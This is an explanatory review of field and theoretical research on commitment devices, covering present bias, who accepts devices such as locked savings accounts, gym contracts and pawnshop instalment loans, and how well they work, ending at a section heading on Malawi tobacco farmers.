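# Commitment devices: field evidence on who binds themselves, how often it holds, and how people get out

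## What a commitment device is and why people need one

A commitment device is a voluntary arrangement that removes or penalises some of a person's own future options. A saver who expects to raid her savings opens an account that stays shut until December. A smoker deposits money with a bank and loses it if he is still smoking in six months. Other people cut up their credit cards, keep no alcohol in the house, or take only a fixed amount of cash to a party. In each case, the person expects to be tempted later and acts beforehand.

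People often fail to carry out the plans that commitment devices are meant to help with. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economic research, cites a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, in which 52% were confident of success and 12% succeeded. About 70% of American smokers want to quit completely, and roughly one attempt in twenty works.

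Bryan and colleagues define a commitment device as an arrangement that makes some future choices less attractive or impossible and meets two conditions. The person must be guarding mainly against their own failure to follow a plan, rather than against changes in prices or the acts of others, and the arrangement must have no strategic purpose towards anyone else. Buying a concert ticket early usually fails the first condition, because the buyer wants to secure a seat. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* fails the second, because its builders wanted to deter an enemy. Since both conditions depend on purpose, the terms of an arrangement do not settle whether it is a commitment device. Someone who buys one chocolate bar instead of a box may be rationing herself, or may only want one.

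### The parts of a device

The smoker's account is a real product that a bank in the Philippines offered under the name CARES, and it shows the parts of a commitment device. The rule is that the smoker must pass a urine test for smoking six months after opening the account. The penalty is the account balance, which a smoker who fails the test forfeits. Someone has to verify compliance, and the bank relies on the urine test rather than the smoker's word. The last part is a key-holder, the person or body able to release someone from a commitment or waive its penalty. Here that is presumably the bank, since it holds the money.

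A savings account can use a lock instead of a penalty. With SEED, another Philippine account, savers chose either a date or a target balance and could not withdraw until they reached it. The bank can easily check both, so whether the commitment holds depends almost entirely on the lock and on who can open it.

In the oldest example, too, someone else controls the release. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), which began the economic theory of commitment, opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus orders his crew to bind him, and to tighten the ropes if he begs to be freed. It is harder to bind yourself this way with an ordinary contract. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) considers a contract that would oblige a consumer to give part of next period's income to an outside party, who would save it for her. When the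 time came, she would want to renegotiate, and American courts would generally not enforce a penalty against her. US contract law lets the parties agree on compensation for a loss but not on a punishment, and the outside party loses nothing when she fails to save. A device that takes the money at the start avoids part of this difficulty, since nobody has to sue for it.

### Hard and soft commitment

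A hard commitment binds people with a lock on money or a material penalty. Breaking a soft commitment, such as a label, a pledge or a plan, has only psychological or social consequences. Bryan and colleagues give as an example of a hard commitment a savings account on which the saver forfeits interest after missing a monthly instalment. Their example of a soft one is a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". They treat the difference as a matter of degree, ranging from slight guilt to a penalty so severe that it in effect removes the option.

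Many devices mix the two. SEED had a hard lock, but it was also labeled as an account for reaching a goal, and Bryan and colleagues point out that savers may have put up with the lock to get the label. If so, SEED's popularity is weaker evidence of demand for locks than it seems.

Economic theory also doesn't easily explain why soft commitments should work, because a calculating person should ignore a pledge that carries no material penalty for breaking it. Yet Bryan and colleagues judge that soft commitments are more common than hard ones, and they call for a better theory of them but don't offer one.

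### Why plans fail: the β–δ model

The standard explanation of why people need commitment devices starts from time inconsistency, in which a person's ranking of two future options changes merely because time passes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, most people would put the work off, though they have learned nothing new.

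Strotz showed that if each further day of delay shrinks the value of a reward by the same proportion (exponential discounting), the plan that looked best yesterday still looks best today. If the weight on a reward depends on its distance from the present in any other way, people will generally abandon their own plans. But exponential discounting cannot describe ordinary impatience. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, consider somebody who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded over a year, that gives 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, so this person would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year, which is far more impatient than people are.

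The β–δ model deals with the problem by adding one number. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe altruism between generations, and Laibson's 1997 paper applied it to the conflict between one person's present and future selves. At time *t* the person maximises

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

where *u* is well-being in each period and δ is ordinary long-run discounting, very close to 1 when the periods are days. The parameter β measures present bias, the extra weight that people give to costs and benefits that fall now. At β = 1 there is none, and lower values mean more. Because β multiplies every future period alike, it makes no difference to a choice between two future dates. It matters only once one of those dates has become today. In the April example, with δ = 1, the comparison on 1 April is between 7 hours now and 8β later, so anybody with β below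 7/8 puts the work off.

Suppose a saver with δ = 1 and β = 0.5 can make a deposit that means giving up 6 units that day and gaining 10 later. The units are well-being rather than money because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin insist in their 2015 paper, present bias concerns when people feel a sacrifice or benefit, not when a payment changes hands. A week earlier, both the sacrifice and the return are in the future, so β scales both and the deposit looks worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = +2. On the day itself, the sacrifice is immediate and β scales only the return, so the deposit looks worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and she doesn't make it. The week after, she can sincerely plan the next deposit, which will again look worth +2.

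How biased she is and how much of that bias she foresees are separate questions. β̃ is the value of β she believes she will have on the day. A sophisticated person foresees her bias fully (β̃ = β), while a naive person doesn't foresee it at all (β̃ = 1). A partially naive person has a β̃ between β and 1, so she expects some bias but less than she will have. The table shows four savers who all have a true β of 0.5.

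| Saver | β̃ | What she expects the deposit to be worth on the day | Does she see a need to bind herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 0.5 | −6 + 5 = −1 | Yes |
| Partially naive | 0.55 | −6 + 5.5 = −0.5 | Yes |
| Partially naive | 0.7 | −6 + 7 = +1 | No |
| Naive | 1 | −6 + 10 = +4 | No |

Without a device, none of the four makes the deposit, so failing to save doesn't show whether people foresaw it. This is why economists are interested in who accepts a device. In this example, the cutoff for wanting one is β̃ = 0.6. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, expects partially naive people to accept a device that costs them nothing, because they recognise some of their own inconsistency. But the saver with β̃ = 0.7 also recognises some of hers, and she still doesn't want one. A partially naive person who does bind herself may also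 choose terms too weak to hold her.

O'Donoghue and Rabin thought in 1999 that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive about their self-control. Christmas clubs (accounts that hold savings back until December) are a sign of sophistication, while a smoker who keeps predicting that he will have the willpower to quit tomorrow shows naivety. Sophisticated people still face temptation. Without a commitment device, a sophisticated person has to rely on what Strotz called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually carry out. Foresight can even make matters worse, because someone who is certain she will eventually become addicted may conclude that she might as well start now.

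### The price of being bound

On this account, everyone who knows they have a present bias should be looking for commitment devices. Strotz had already noticed that precommitment is rare and thought this needed explaining. He attributed it to uncertainty. People do not know what they will want later or what opportunities they will have, so they will pay to keep their options open as well as to close them.

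Suppose, in the deposit example, that with probability *p* a medical bill arrives in the same week, raising the saver's loss from going without the money from 6 to 20. If she is bound, she gains 4 in an ordinary week and loses 10 in a bad one. A sophisticated saver who is free knows she will not deposit in either case, and gets 0. Binding is therefore worth it only if 4(1 − *p*) is greater than 10*p*, which means *p* must be below 2/7, or about 29%. Above that she is right to refuse, but an observer cannot tell her apart from a naive saver who refuses because she sees no problem. A key-holder who could recognise a real emergency would ease the trade-off, though often only the saver knows her circumstances.

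*Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson 2015) illustrates this with dollar figures. A person has a task that takes about an hour, such as joining a workplace pension plan. Each day, the effort is equally likely to cost her any amount from $0 to $40, depending on what else she has to do, and each day of delay costs her $5. She is fully sophisticated and has β = 0.7, which Laibson takes as typical. She turns down a free, binding deadline that would require her to do the task on the first day.

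Solving Laibson's equations with these numbers shows why. Without a deadline, she does the task on the first day that it costs her less than about $14.70, and can expect to pay roughly $16 in total effort and delay. With the deadline she would pay $20 on average, because she might have to act on a bad day. Somebody with no present bias would pay $15. So her procrastination costs her about $1, and the deadline would raise her expected cost by about $4. Adding $5 for the fee and bother of setting up a contract also removes most of the demand that the model predicts in other cases. Partial naivety reduces demand further, since a person who underestimates her procrastination sees less to gain from stopping it.

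These results apply to one kind of task. Binding oneself can be worthwhile where delay does more damage or circumstances vary less, and Laibson leaves open how many real situations are like that. Still, when few people accept a commitment device, we can't assume that the rest are naive about their self-control.

### Other reasons to lock money away

Acceptance is also hard to interpret, because people lock money away for reasons that have nothing to do with present bias. A husband, a cousin or a neighbour can ask for cash kept at home, and a locked account gives the saver an excuse to refuse. It also protects the money from thieves. Some savers are forgetful and like any arrangement that moves the money automatically. By the strict definition none of this is commitment, and Bryan and colleagues leave devices for controlling a spouse or neighbours out of their review. But they say there is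 strong evidence for such motives in developing countries, and they concede that people would want the lock whether they were trying to control themselves or others.

In parts of West Africa, savers accept negative interest to have deposit collectors hold their money. They may be protecting it from themselves or from other people. In the most direct test that Bryan and colleagues could find, in the Philippines, people whose survey answers suggested present bias were *less* likely to use a collection service, the opposite of what the first explanation predicts. However, the researchers had offered the same people SEED accounts earlier, so those who wanted to restrict access to their savings may already have done so. A spouse can be the person from whom a saver is hiding money or the person who keeps it safe. *Does marriage work as a savings commitment device?* examined the second possibility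 in an experiment in Vietnam.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argue that economists are too quick to attribute any commitment they observe to sophisticated present bias, and they add some less obvious cases. Assets that are hard to sell usually pay a higher return, so a naive investor may hold plenty of them just for the return, expecting not to need the money for years. A shopper who buys snacks in small packets may be restraining herself, or she may wrongly predict each time that she won't want many. And some people commit themselves so that they can enjoy looking forward to something. The argument seems fair, especially for savings accounts, where family pressure, safety and a pleasant label can also be reasons to open a locked account. A contract under which a smoker loses his own money if he fails to quit is harder to explain in any of these ways.

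### Take-up and follow-through

The people who accept a device differ from those who refuse it, so many field experiments report an intention-to-treat estimate, which compares everyone offered the device, whether or not they accepted, with a control group that received no offer. For SEED, this estimate was a rise of about 80% in savings at the bank after one year. The estimated effect on those who opened an account was about 300%, because that calculation attributes the whole difference to the 28% who opened one.

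Take-up is the share of people offered a commitment who accept it, such as the 28% for SEED. Follow-through is the share of those who accepted who then do what they committed to. The two can differ widely. Some alcoholics take disulfiram (sold as Antabuse), a drug that makes them ill if they drink. Starting the drug means accepting a severe penalty for drinking, but they can stop taking it, and in field studies the share who stay on it is often below 20%. Multiplying take-up by follow-through gives the share of everyone offered a device who both accept it and do as they planned. If half of people accept a device and a fifth of those keep to it, that share is one in ten. This does not measure the device's effect, since some of those people would have kept to their plan anyway.

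## How many people choose to bind themselves

Take-up varies widely between offers. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies in which people could bind themselves for free and got no financial reward for doing so. The lowest rate is 4%, in one arm of a study of savings and credit contracts, and the highest is 93%, among Kenyans who could choose less frequent payments. Average take-up depends a good deal on what the device does and whose money is at stake.

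| Device | Own money at stake | Researchers' money or goods | Other stakes, such as grades | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises a missed target (14 studies) | 22% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Removes options (21 studies) | 42% | 63% | 43% | 45% |

These averages give every study equal weight, and two studies appear in both rows because they tested both kinds of device. Take-up of the penalty contracts ranges from 11%, for one that put Filipino smokers' own deposits at risk, to 73%, for one that put students' grade points at risk if they missed deadlines. People accept a penalty about twice as often when the researchers supply the money, presumably because losing a windfall hurts less than losing savings. People also accept locks on their own money more readily than penalties, and a saver who regrets a lock still gets her money back after a wait.

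J-PAL's *Commitments to Save* (2021), a review by a network of economists who run randomised trials, reports take-up above 20% for all 21 savings products it covers. This is weaker evidence of demand for commitment than it sounds. Two products have a rate of 100% because the trial automatically enrolled employees of an Afghan telecommunications company. Two others, in Ugandan schools, have no sign-up rate, so the review gives the share of pupils who saved. Several products, such as a metal box to which the owner keeps the key, barely restrict savers.

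The rate also depends on what counts as accepting. J-PAL reports that 21% of farmers offered a locked account in Malawi signed up and 6% used it. Carrera and colleagues list the same trial at 6%. In Kenya, everyone offered a locked box for health savings took one, and 65% had money in it six months later.

### What a price does to demand

Few people will pay to reduce their own options. Laibson cites an experiment on work effort by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), *Working Over Time*, in which commitment was popular when free and unpopular at any positive price. He knows of one exception, a study of drinkers in India. He also observes that businesses have sold very little commitment without help from behavioural economists or their students. Even stickK, which sells commitment contracts, was started by two economists, Ian Ayres and Dean Karlan, and a Yale student they recruited.

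Laibson's model gives a reason to expect this. Changing the numbers in his pension-plan example, where the worker turns down a free deadline, shows how narrow the conditions for accepting one are. Let *m* be the average effort cost ($20 in the example), *s* the distance from the average to either end of the range (also $20), and *L* the daily cost of delay ($5). She wants a free deadline only if

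[*s* − (1 − β̃)*m*] / (2 − β̃) < *L* < [*s* + (1 − β̃)*m*] / β̃

If *L* is too low, she would rather keep the freedom to wait for an easy day. If it is too high, she expects to do the task on the first day even without a deadline.

A sophisticated worker with β = β̃ = 0.7 accepts the deadline only if delay costs between about $10.80 and $37.10 a day. With less uncertainty about effort costs, she also accepts it when delay costs $5 a day, provided the range of effort costs is narrower than $7.50 to $32.50. If she is partially naive and believes her β will be 0.85, she accepts only if delay costs between $14.80 and $27.10 a day, and if she is fully naive, she doesn't accept at any cost of delay.

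With effort costs between $0 and $40, the deadline helps the sophisticated worker most when delay costs about $22 a day, and even then it saves her just under $2. The partially naive worker thinks it would save her less than 50 cents. Neither would buy a contract that cost $5 to arrange. Laibson concludes that people may well adopt commitment when it is free or nearly free, but that demand for it is a special case.

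Carrera and colleagues extend this reasoning to contracts with penalties and to other patterns of uncertainty. In one of their examples, nobody with a β̃ of 0.8 or more wants any such contract once there is a 20% chance that the effort won't be worth it. The rates in the table are therefore puzzling, because a third to a half of people say yes even though this reasoning suggests that ordinary uncertainty should put most of them off.

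### Contracts to go to the gym more, and less

Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 payable only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. About two-thirds also made the same choice with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. The conditional payment can never pay more than the certain one, so the obvious reason to prefer it is to make oneself exercise. When the threshold was 8 visits, 64% chose the conditional payment, compared with 49% at 12 visits and 32% at 16.

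The researchers then offered the reverse choice, between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member stayed *below* the same number of visits. Between 27% and 34% accepted the conditional payment, depending on the threshold. A few people may want to exercise less, but taking both contracts makes no sense as a form of self-control, and nearly half of those who took a contract to attend more also took the one to attend less. People who took one were also more likely to take the other. At the 12-visit threshold, 67% of those who chose the contract to attend less also chose the contract to attend more, compared with 49% of the whole sample.

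Confusion about the wording doesn't seem to explain this. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were likely to meet a "more" contract and unlikely to meet a "fewer" contract, so they could tell the two apart. Over 95% answered two numeracy questions correctly, and excluding people who failed an attention or comprehension check lowered demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. People who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits were nearly as likely to accept a "fewer" contract as those who expected to stay within it, so the takers weren't mainly people who would have met the terms anyway.

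The remaining explanation is that people misjudge the value of unfamiliar contracts or simply like saying yes. Some may assume that anything a researcher offers must be good. These errors don't cancel out in a yes-or-no choice, and they make up a larger share of measured take-up when fewer people want the contract. Suppose 5% of people truly want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes. Then 4.5% accept because they want it and 9.5% accept by mistake, so take-up is 14%, nearly three times the real demand.

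Those who accepted might still have been the members with the worst self-control problems. To check, the researchers measured present bias independently of the contracts. They asked members to predict their visits under payments from nothing to $12 a visit, and to state the largest fixed sum they would give up for each payment scheme. Then they assigned some of the payments at random and counted visits from the centre's entry records.

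Without payment, members predicted 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2, which indicates naivety. Yet they seemed to foresee part of the problem, because they valued a scheme paying $1 a visit at $18.30 while expecting to earn only about $12.92 from it, as if they were willing to pay for a reason to go. The researchers suspected that social pressure had inflated this valuation, so they based their main measure on larger payments. That measure was lower but still positive. From the gaps between what members wanted, predicted and did, they estimated an average β (actual present bias, where 1 means none) of 0.55 and an average β̃ (the β members believed they had) of 0.84. Members therefore recognised about 36% of their present bias, or 0.16 of the 0.45 shortfall from 1.

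Members who took the contracts did not differ much from those who didn't. Those who accepted the 12-visit contract had an estimated present-bias parameter (β) of 0.50 and a perceived one (β̃) of 0.81. Members who overestimated their attendance more were slightly more likely to sign up, the opposite of what one would expect if signing up showed self-knowledge.

The experiment also directly changed how well members knew their own attendance. In the second and third waves of recruitment, the researchers showed a random half of members a graph of their past visits and asked them to estimate their weekly average from it. These members were also told that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Estimated β̃ was 0.78 in this group and 0.86 among members who received no information, so the treatment made people more sophisticated. Take-up of the contract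 fell by 8 percentage points, from 52% in the comparison group, whereas it should have risen if sophistication drove demand for commitment. Members who saw their record more clearly were less confident of reaching the target, so they thought the contract was more likely to lose them $80. A simpler treatment in the first wave, which showed only the graph, changed neither predictions nor take-up.

When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it added about 3.5 visits for members who had said they wanted it and about 4.0 for those who had not. But 35% of the members who wanted the contract and got it missed the target. Judged by members' long-run preferences, which leave out the extra weight people put on the present, the average person who accepted was worse off by $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for the 12-visit contract and $10.51 for the 16-visit contract. A subsidy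 of $1.90 a visit for everyone would have raised average attendance by as much as offering the 12-visit contract. It would also have been more efficient, because a subsidy spreads the extra visits across more people and days, while people under a contract put visits off and crowd them into the end of the month.

The dollar losses come from a model and apply to one gym and one set of contracts. Carrera and colleagues accept that people may make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, and practice may help too. They cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which take-up was associated with time inconsistency only after the workers had used the contracts repeatedly. Still, mistaken take-up is a particular problem for interpreting the low rates found when people risk their own money. An 11% take-up rate could reflect a small group who know themselves well or a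 small group who accept most things they are offered, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone. Only 17 of the 33 studies mention alternative explanations of this sort.

### Pawnshop borrowers who turned down a cheaper loan

Refusals are just as hard to interpret, because an ordinary trial can't show how people who turned down a device would have done with it. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) got around this problem with an experiment on about 4,500 customers at six branches of a Mexico City pawnbroker.

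A borrower there leaves gold jewellery, receives 70% of its value in cash and pays interest of 7% a month. She has 90 days to repay, plus a 15-day grace period, and can pay any amount at any time. If she has not repaid or renewed the loan by then, she loses the jewellery and whatever she has paid. Under the standard contract, 44% of loans ended that way.

The researchers designed an alternative with the same interest rate and loan size, but with three equal monthly instalments and a late fee of 2% of the instalment. Since borrowers could already pay monthly under the standard contract, the new one added only a schedule and a penalty. Each day, a computer determined whether a branch would give every borrower the standard contract, give every borrower the instalment contract, or let borrowers choose.

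When borrowers had a choice, only 11% picked the instalments. Yet requiring instalments cut the average cost of borrowing, including the value of lost jewellery, by 19%, from 942 pesos to 759. It also reduced default by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5% of the original rate.

Comparing the three kinds of day shows how instalments would affect the people who refuse them. Average costs were 183 pesos lower than under the standard contract when instalments were compulsory, and 12 pesos lower when they were optional. The 171-peso difference must come from the 89% who refuse when they can, so they would save an average of about 171 ÷ 0.89, or 192 pesos each. This assumes that a contract works the same way whether or not the borrower chose it, which seems reasonable for a payment schedule. The 95% confidence interval runs from 92 to 291 pesos, so people who refused instalments would clearly have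 saved money on average.

The trial is less clear on whether the people who refused would have saved as much as those who accepted. The estimated saving for the accepters is 112 pesos, but so few people accepted that the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 900 pesos to a gain of 1,100. By contrast, the estimated reduction in default is larger for the accepters, at 37 percentage points compared with 4 for those who refused, though the 37-point estimate is also very imprecise. Weak evidence also suggests that the accepters were at higher risk of default to begin with. The trial therefore shows that many people refused a contract that would have saved them money, but not that their choice was unrelated to need.

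Refusing could still have been sensible, because paying early ties up cash and about nine in ten borrowers said they were pawning because of an emergency. DiTraglia and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that borrowers had to borrow the early payments elsewhere at 7% a month, and the average saving was still 107 pesos. Impatience alone would explain the refusals only if borrowers had discount rates above 1,000%. The researchers add that lower financial costs do not prove that borrowers were better off overall.

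They favour overconfidence as the explanation. On average, borrowers put their chance of recovering the jewellery at 92%, and 72% were certain they would. Of those on the standard contract, 54% avoided default. Someone who is sure she will repay on time has no reason to want a penalty for paying late. However, this explanation fits the averages better than it fits individual choices, because neither overconfidence nor present bias, as the survey measured them, predicted who chose the instalments.

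The 11% rate is at the bottom of the range for penalty contracts. The average was 37% across 14 earlier penalty studies, and 22% across those in which people risked their own money. DiTraglia and colleagues compare the 11% with the 22%, which they mistakenly describe as the average for all 14 studies. The 22% is probably still the fairer comparison, because the loan was secured on the borrower's own jewellery.

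On other days, the researchers invited borrowers to sign a personal promise to pay monthly, with no fee for breaking it. Of those invited, 33% signed, three times as many as accepted the fee. The promise had no clear effect on costs or default. When the researchers made it compulsory, the estimated saving was 18 pesos, but the margin of error ran from a saving of 142 pesos to an added cost of 106.

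No pawnbroker in the city offered instalments outside the trial. The researchers estimate that the contract lowers the lender's profit by 12% to 19% per borrower, because lenders earn more from a default than from a repaid loan. Besides the reason Laibson gives, commitment is scarce in the market because the only business able to sell it would sometimes earn less by doing so.

### Whether the people who need commitment want it

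The pawnshop results suggest that the people with the worst self-control problems may want commitment least. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) provides the best direct evidence for this. In two home grocery delivery programmes, customers chose their food in advance, and many changed their order when given the chance at the last moment. When the researchers let them commit to the advance order, around half accepted, and these tended to be the people whose choices had been more consistent. Sadoff and colleagues infer that people with larger self-control problems are less likely to know about them.

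Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found the reverse in an experiment where people allocated effortful tasks over time. Participants whose choices showed more time inconsistency were more likely to want commitment. But Carrera and colleagues point out that 59% of participants accepted commitment, while only 33% qualified as present-biased. Even if all the present-biased participants accepted, at least 26 of the 59 percentage points came from people with no measured bias. Time inconsistency can therefore correlate with acceptance even when many people accept for reasons unrelated to self-control. Since demand fell sharply once commitment had a small price, many of those who accepted cannot have valued it much.

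Five of the twelve trials that J-PAL reviewed tested whether present-biased people were more likely to sign up for savings products, and most found no difference. Present-biased people were more likely to open the payroll savings account in Ghana and the original SEED account in the Philippines, but not a later copy of SEED at another bank. Carrera and colleagues note that the original SEED result appeared only among women, and only when the SEED researchers measured present bias with questions about money rather than about rice or ice cream.

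Questions about money may be a poor test of present bias. *Poverty and Economic Decision Making* reports an experiment that surveyed low-income American households either before or after payday. People surveyed before payday acted as if they were more present-biased about money, but not about tasks requiring effort. Someone who prefers $50 today to $60 next month may just be short of cash. If so, some of the people classed as present-biased in savings trials were only short of cash that week, which would make any true link between present bias and take-up harder to detect.

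A negative link can also arise in two ways. The most biased people may not know that they are biased, as Sadoff and colleagues suppose, or they may know and refuse because they expect to fail and pay the penalty. The gym results point to the second explanation. Members who had attended least often were much more biased (β = 0.38, against 0.68 for the more frequent visitors), but both groups recognised about 36% of their bias, and giving people a more accurate picture of themselves reduced demand for commitment. In the grocery case, a customer who commits to her advance order has no target to miss and no penalty to fear, so ignorance of the problem is a more plausible reason for refusing.

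This evidence doesn't support a general rule that the people who most need commitment want it least. The pattern holds for the grocery customers but not for work effort, and in most other settings the relationship is too weak to detect. This is still a problem for voluntary schemes, because an offer that attracts people more or less regardless of need will miss most of those it could help.

The two explanations also imply different remedies. People who don't know about their bias might accept a device if someone showed them their record. People who expect to fail need a device with a smaller penalty for failure, and showing them their record could discourage them from accepting one.

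### The effect of timing

Demand also changes with the day people receive the offer. In *Patience Across Payday*, Dykstra (2024) recruited 1,229 American online workers whose main income was a monthly salary from another job. Each had a 1% chance of winning $50 and chose whether to receive any winnings on a future payday or three weeks after it, when money tends to run short. Waiting earned no interest. The payday was always at least a month away, so present bias in the strict sense could not affect the choice. The groups differed only in the day Dykstra asked them.

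Dykstra estimates that 34.5% of people who decided on the day after payday chose the later date. Eight days before payday, the rate was 11.8 percentage points higher. The increase was 16.2 points among people with only one source of income besides their online work, who have fewer ways to cover a shortfall. The increases at eleven, five and two days before payday were too small to distinguish from zero in the full sample.

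The peak came when people felt poorest. Eight days before payday, 68% said they were low on cash, compared with 57% the day after it. They presumably had even less money two days before payday, but by then they were about to be paid. Dykstra suggests that being short of money makes it easier to imagine being short again, so people see the point of protecting themselves. If that is right, self-knowledge depends partly on circumstances, and someone who looks naive just after payday may look sophisticated three weeks later.

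The overall level of demand is weaker evidence than the difference between days, because the offer came close to recommending that people set money aside. It told participants that many people run low on cash towards the end of the month and that setting money aside might help. Everyone read the same text, so the wording cannot explain the rise before payday. Dykstra also predicted a larger effect among people with lower incomes or less access to credit, but did not find one. One possible reason is that people who do small online tasks for extra money are often short of cash whatever their household income.

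## Savings accounts that lock money away

A withdrawal-restriction account is a savings account that pays nothing out until the saver reaches a date or balance she chose. It protects the money she has deposited but doesn't require her to deposit more.

### How the lock works

SEED, a savings account in the Philippines, is the standard example. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed it with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in Mindanao, and describe it in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). Each client chose either a target amount or a month in which she expected a large expense, such as school fees or Christmas, and could not change her choice afterwards. The account paid 4% a year, the same as an ordinary savings account.

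Of the 202 people who opened an account, 140 chose a date and 62 chose an amount. A date lock opens by itself, so a client who makes one deposit and forgets about it can still have her money back in the chosen month. An amount lock opens only when she reaches the target. Ashraf and colleagues conjecture that this makes it the stronger device, since she has to keep depositing to get anything back. But if she gives up, her balance is stranded until she either reaches the target after all or qualifies for an emergency release. (She could also borrow the shortfall from a friend for five minutes, though the researchers saw no sign that anyone did.)

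The bank would release money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the saver provided a hospital bill, a death certificate or a letter from a local official as proof. Nobody had used these exceptions after six months. In the earlier deposit example, a saver could be right to refuse the lock because she might face a medical bill. If a hospital bill reliably excused her from the commitment, she would lose nothing in a bad week and should accept the lock however likely that bill was. But the exceptions covered only events that a document could prove, and they didn't include a bad month for a small business.

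Other accounts have weaker locks. J-PAL describes a payroll account in Ghana that workers can withdraw from before the end of an 18-month cycle if they pay a fee, and a mobile account in Kenya where savers who withdraw early lose only their interest.

### The SEED trial

The trial began with 4,001 clients of two of the bank's branches. Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to the SEED offer, a quarter to a marketing group and a quarter to a control group that received no marketing. Interviewers managed to survey 1,777 of these clients, and the main results cover only them. Marketers then visited the SEED and marketing groups at home or at work, stressed the importance of saving and helped each client set a goal. Only the SEED group could open the new account. Including the marketing group made it possible to separate the effect of the account from the effect of a personal visit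 by the bank.

Of the 842 surveyed clients in the SEED group, the researchers count 710 as having received the offer, and 202 of those (28%) accepted. After a year, average balances at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the SEED group than in the control group. At the time, a visit to a local doctor cost $3 and a month's rice for a family of five cost $20. Average balances had started at only about 500 pesos, so the difference amounted to an 81% increase, the figure for which the trial is known. For clients who opened an account, the estimated extra growth was about 1,715 pesos each.

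| Result after twelve months | SEED group minus control group | SEED group minus marketing group |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in balance | 411 pesos | 288 pesos |
| Median change in balance | 62 pesos | 40 pesos |
| Share of clients whose balance rose | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Share whose balance rose by more than 20% | 10.1 points | 6.4 points |

The famous figure is the least certain in the table. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 70 pesos to a gain of about 890. The average difference between the SEED and marketing groups could easily be due to chance. The last two rows are more reliable because a few very large balances cannot distort them, and they show that the account did more than the visit alone. But the gain for a typical client was small, with a difference in medians of little more than a dollar.

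### What the average hides

After a year, half of the accounts still held just the 100-peso opening minimum. Since 28% of the people offered an account opened one, only about 14% of those offered it went on to use it. Six of the 62 clients with a target amount had reached it. A year may have been too short for some targets, which could be as large as the cost of a new roof, but the other 56 clients had money they could not withdraw except in an emergency.

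Clients with this kind of account promise only not to withdraw early, so someone who locks up 100 pesos until December and never returns has fully kept her commitment. The date accounts did very well by that standard. By the end of the year 110 of them had matured, and in 109 cases the client left the money where it was. Ashraf and colleagues point out that some clients passed up a better interest rate elsewhere in the bank to keep their savings in SEED. This suggests that clients with large balances were attached to the account, but many accounts presumably held too little to be worth a trip to the bank.

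Ashraf and colleagues suggest that some people open a locked account and then don't use it because they are partially naive. A client may know herself well enough to see that a commitment would help, but not well enough to see that she won't keep making deposits. Automatic transfers would have made the deposits for her, but only 2 of the 202 clients chose them. Many said they didn't use their other account regularly enough for transfers to make sense. By contrast, 167 clients paid the bank a small fee for a locked money box, which was easy to break open although only the bank had the key. Balances varied more among account holders whose survey answers suggested present bias, as they would if some of these people foresaw their difficulties and others didn't. The researchers had no good measure of sophistication, so their explanation remains a guess.

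The SEED offer raised savings by an estimated 676 pesos among clients who had not touched their ordinary account in the six months before the trial, but the estimate for those who had is slightly below zero. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that SEED worked mainly by getting dormant savers started. If the main benefit had been stopping impulsive withdrawals, one would expect a larger effect among clients who were using their accounts.

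### Whether the gain lasted

*Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) follows the same clients using a survey after one year, which reached 92% of the original respondents, and bank records after two and a half years. The survey gave no sign that clients had simply moved money from elsewhere. Their savings at other institutions and their physical assets had not fallen, and they had not borrowed more.

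After two and a half years, the increase in savings at the bank had shrunk from 81% to 33% and was no longer statistically significant. Both estimates are imprecise, so some of the apparent decline may be noise. But even clients who had saved a lot in the first year did not use the account repeatedly afterward, which also suggests that the effect faded.

Ashraf and colleagues offer two explanations. Clients may have needed the bank to visit again and help them set a new goal, or the account may have raised their saving only temporarily before they gradually returned to a low level. Either way, when the lock expires, the saver has to decide again whether to commit, this time without a visit from a marketer. Repeated visits would probably cost the bank more than it could earn from such small deposits.

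The one-year survey also gives evidence on why people wanted the lock. Married women offered SEED gained about 0.05 points of say in household decisions, on a scale from 0 (the husband decides) to 2 (the wife decides). The effect was strongest among women who started with less say than most. Their households also bought more of the durable goods that women typically use, and offering the account to men had no such effect. Yet women whose earlier answers suggested present bias became more likely to describe themselves as disciplined savers, which fits self-control better than bargaining with a husband. SEED seems to have served both purposes, so its effect on savings can't be credited to self-control alone.

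### Tobacco farmers in Malawi

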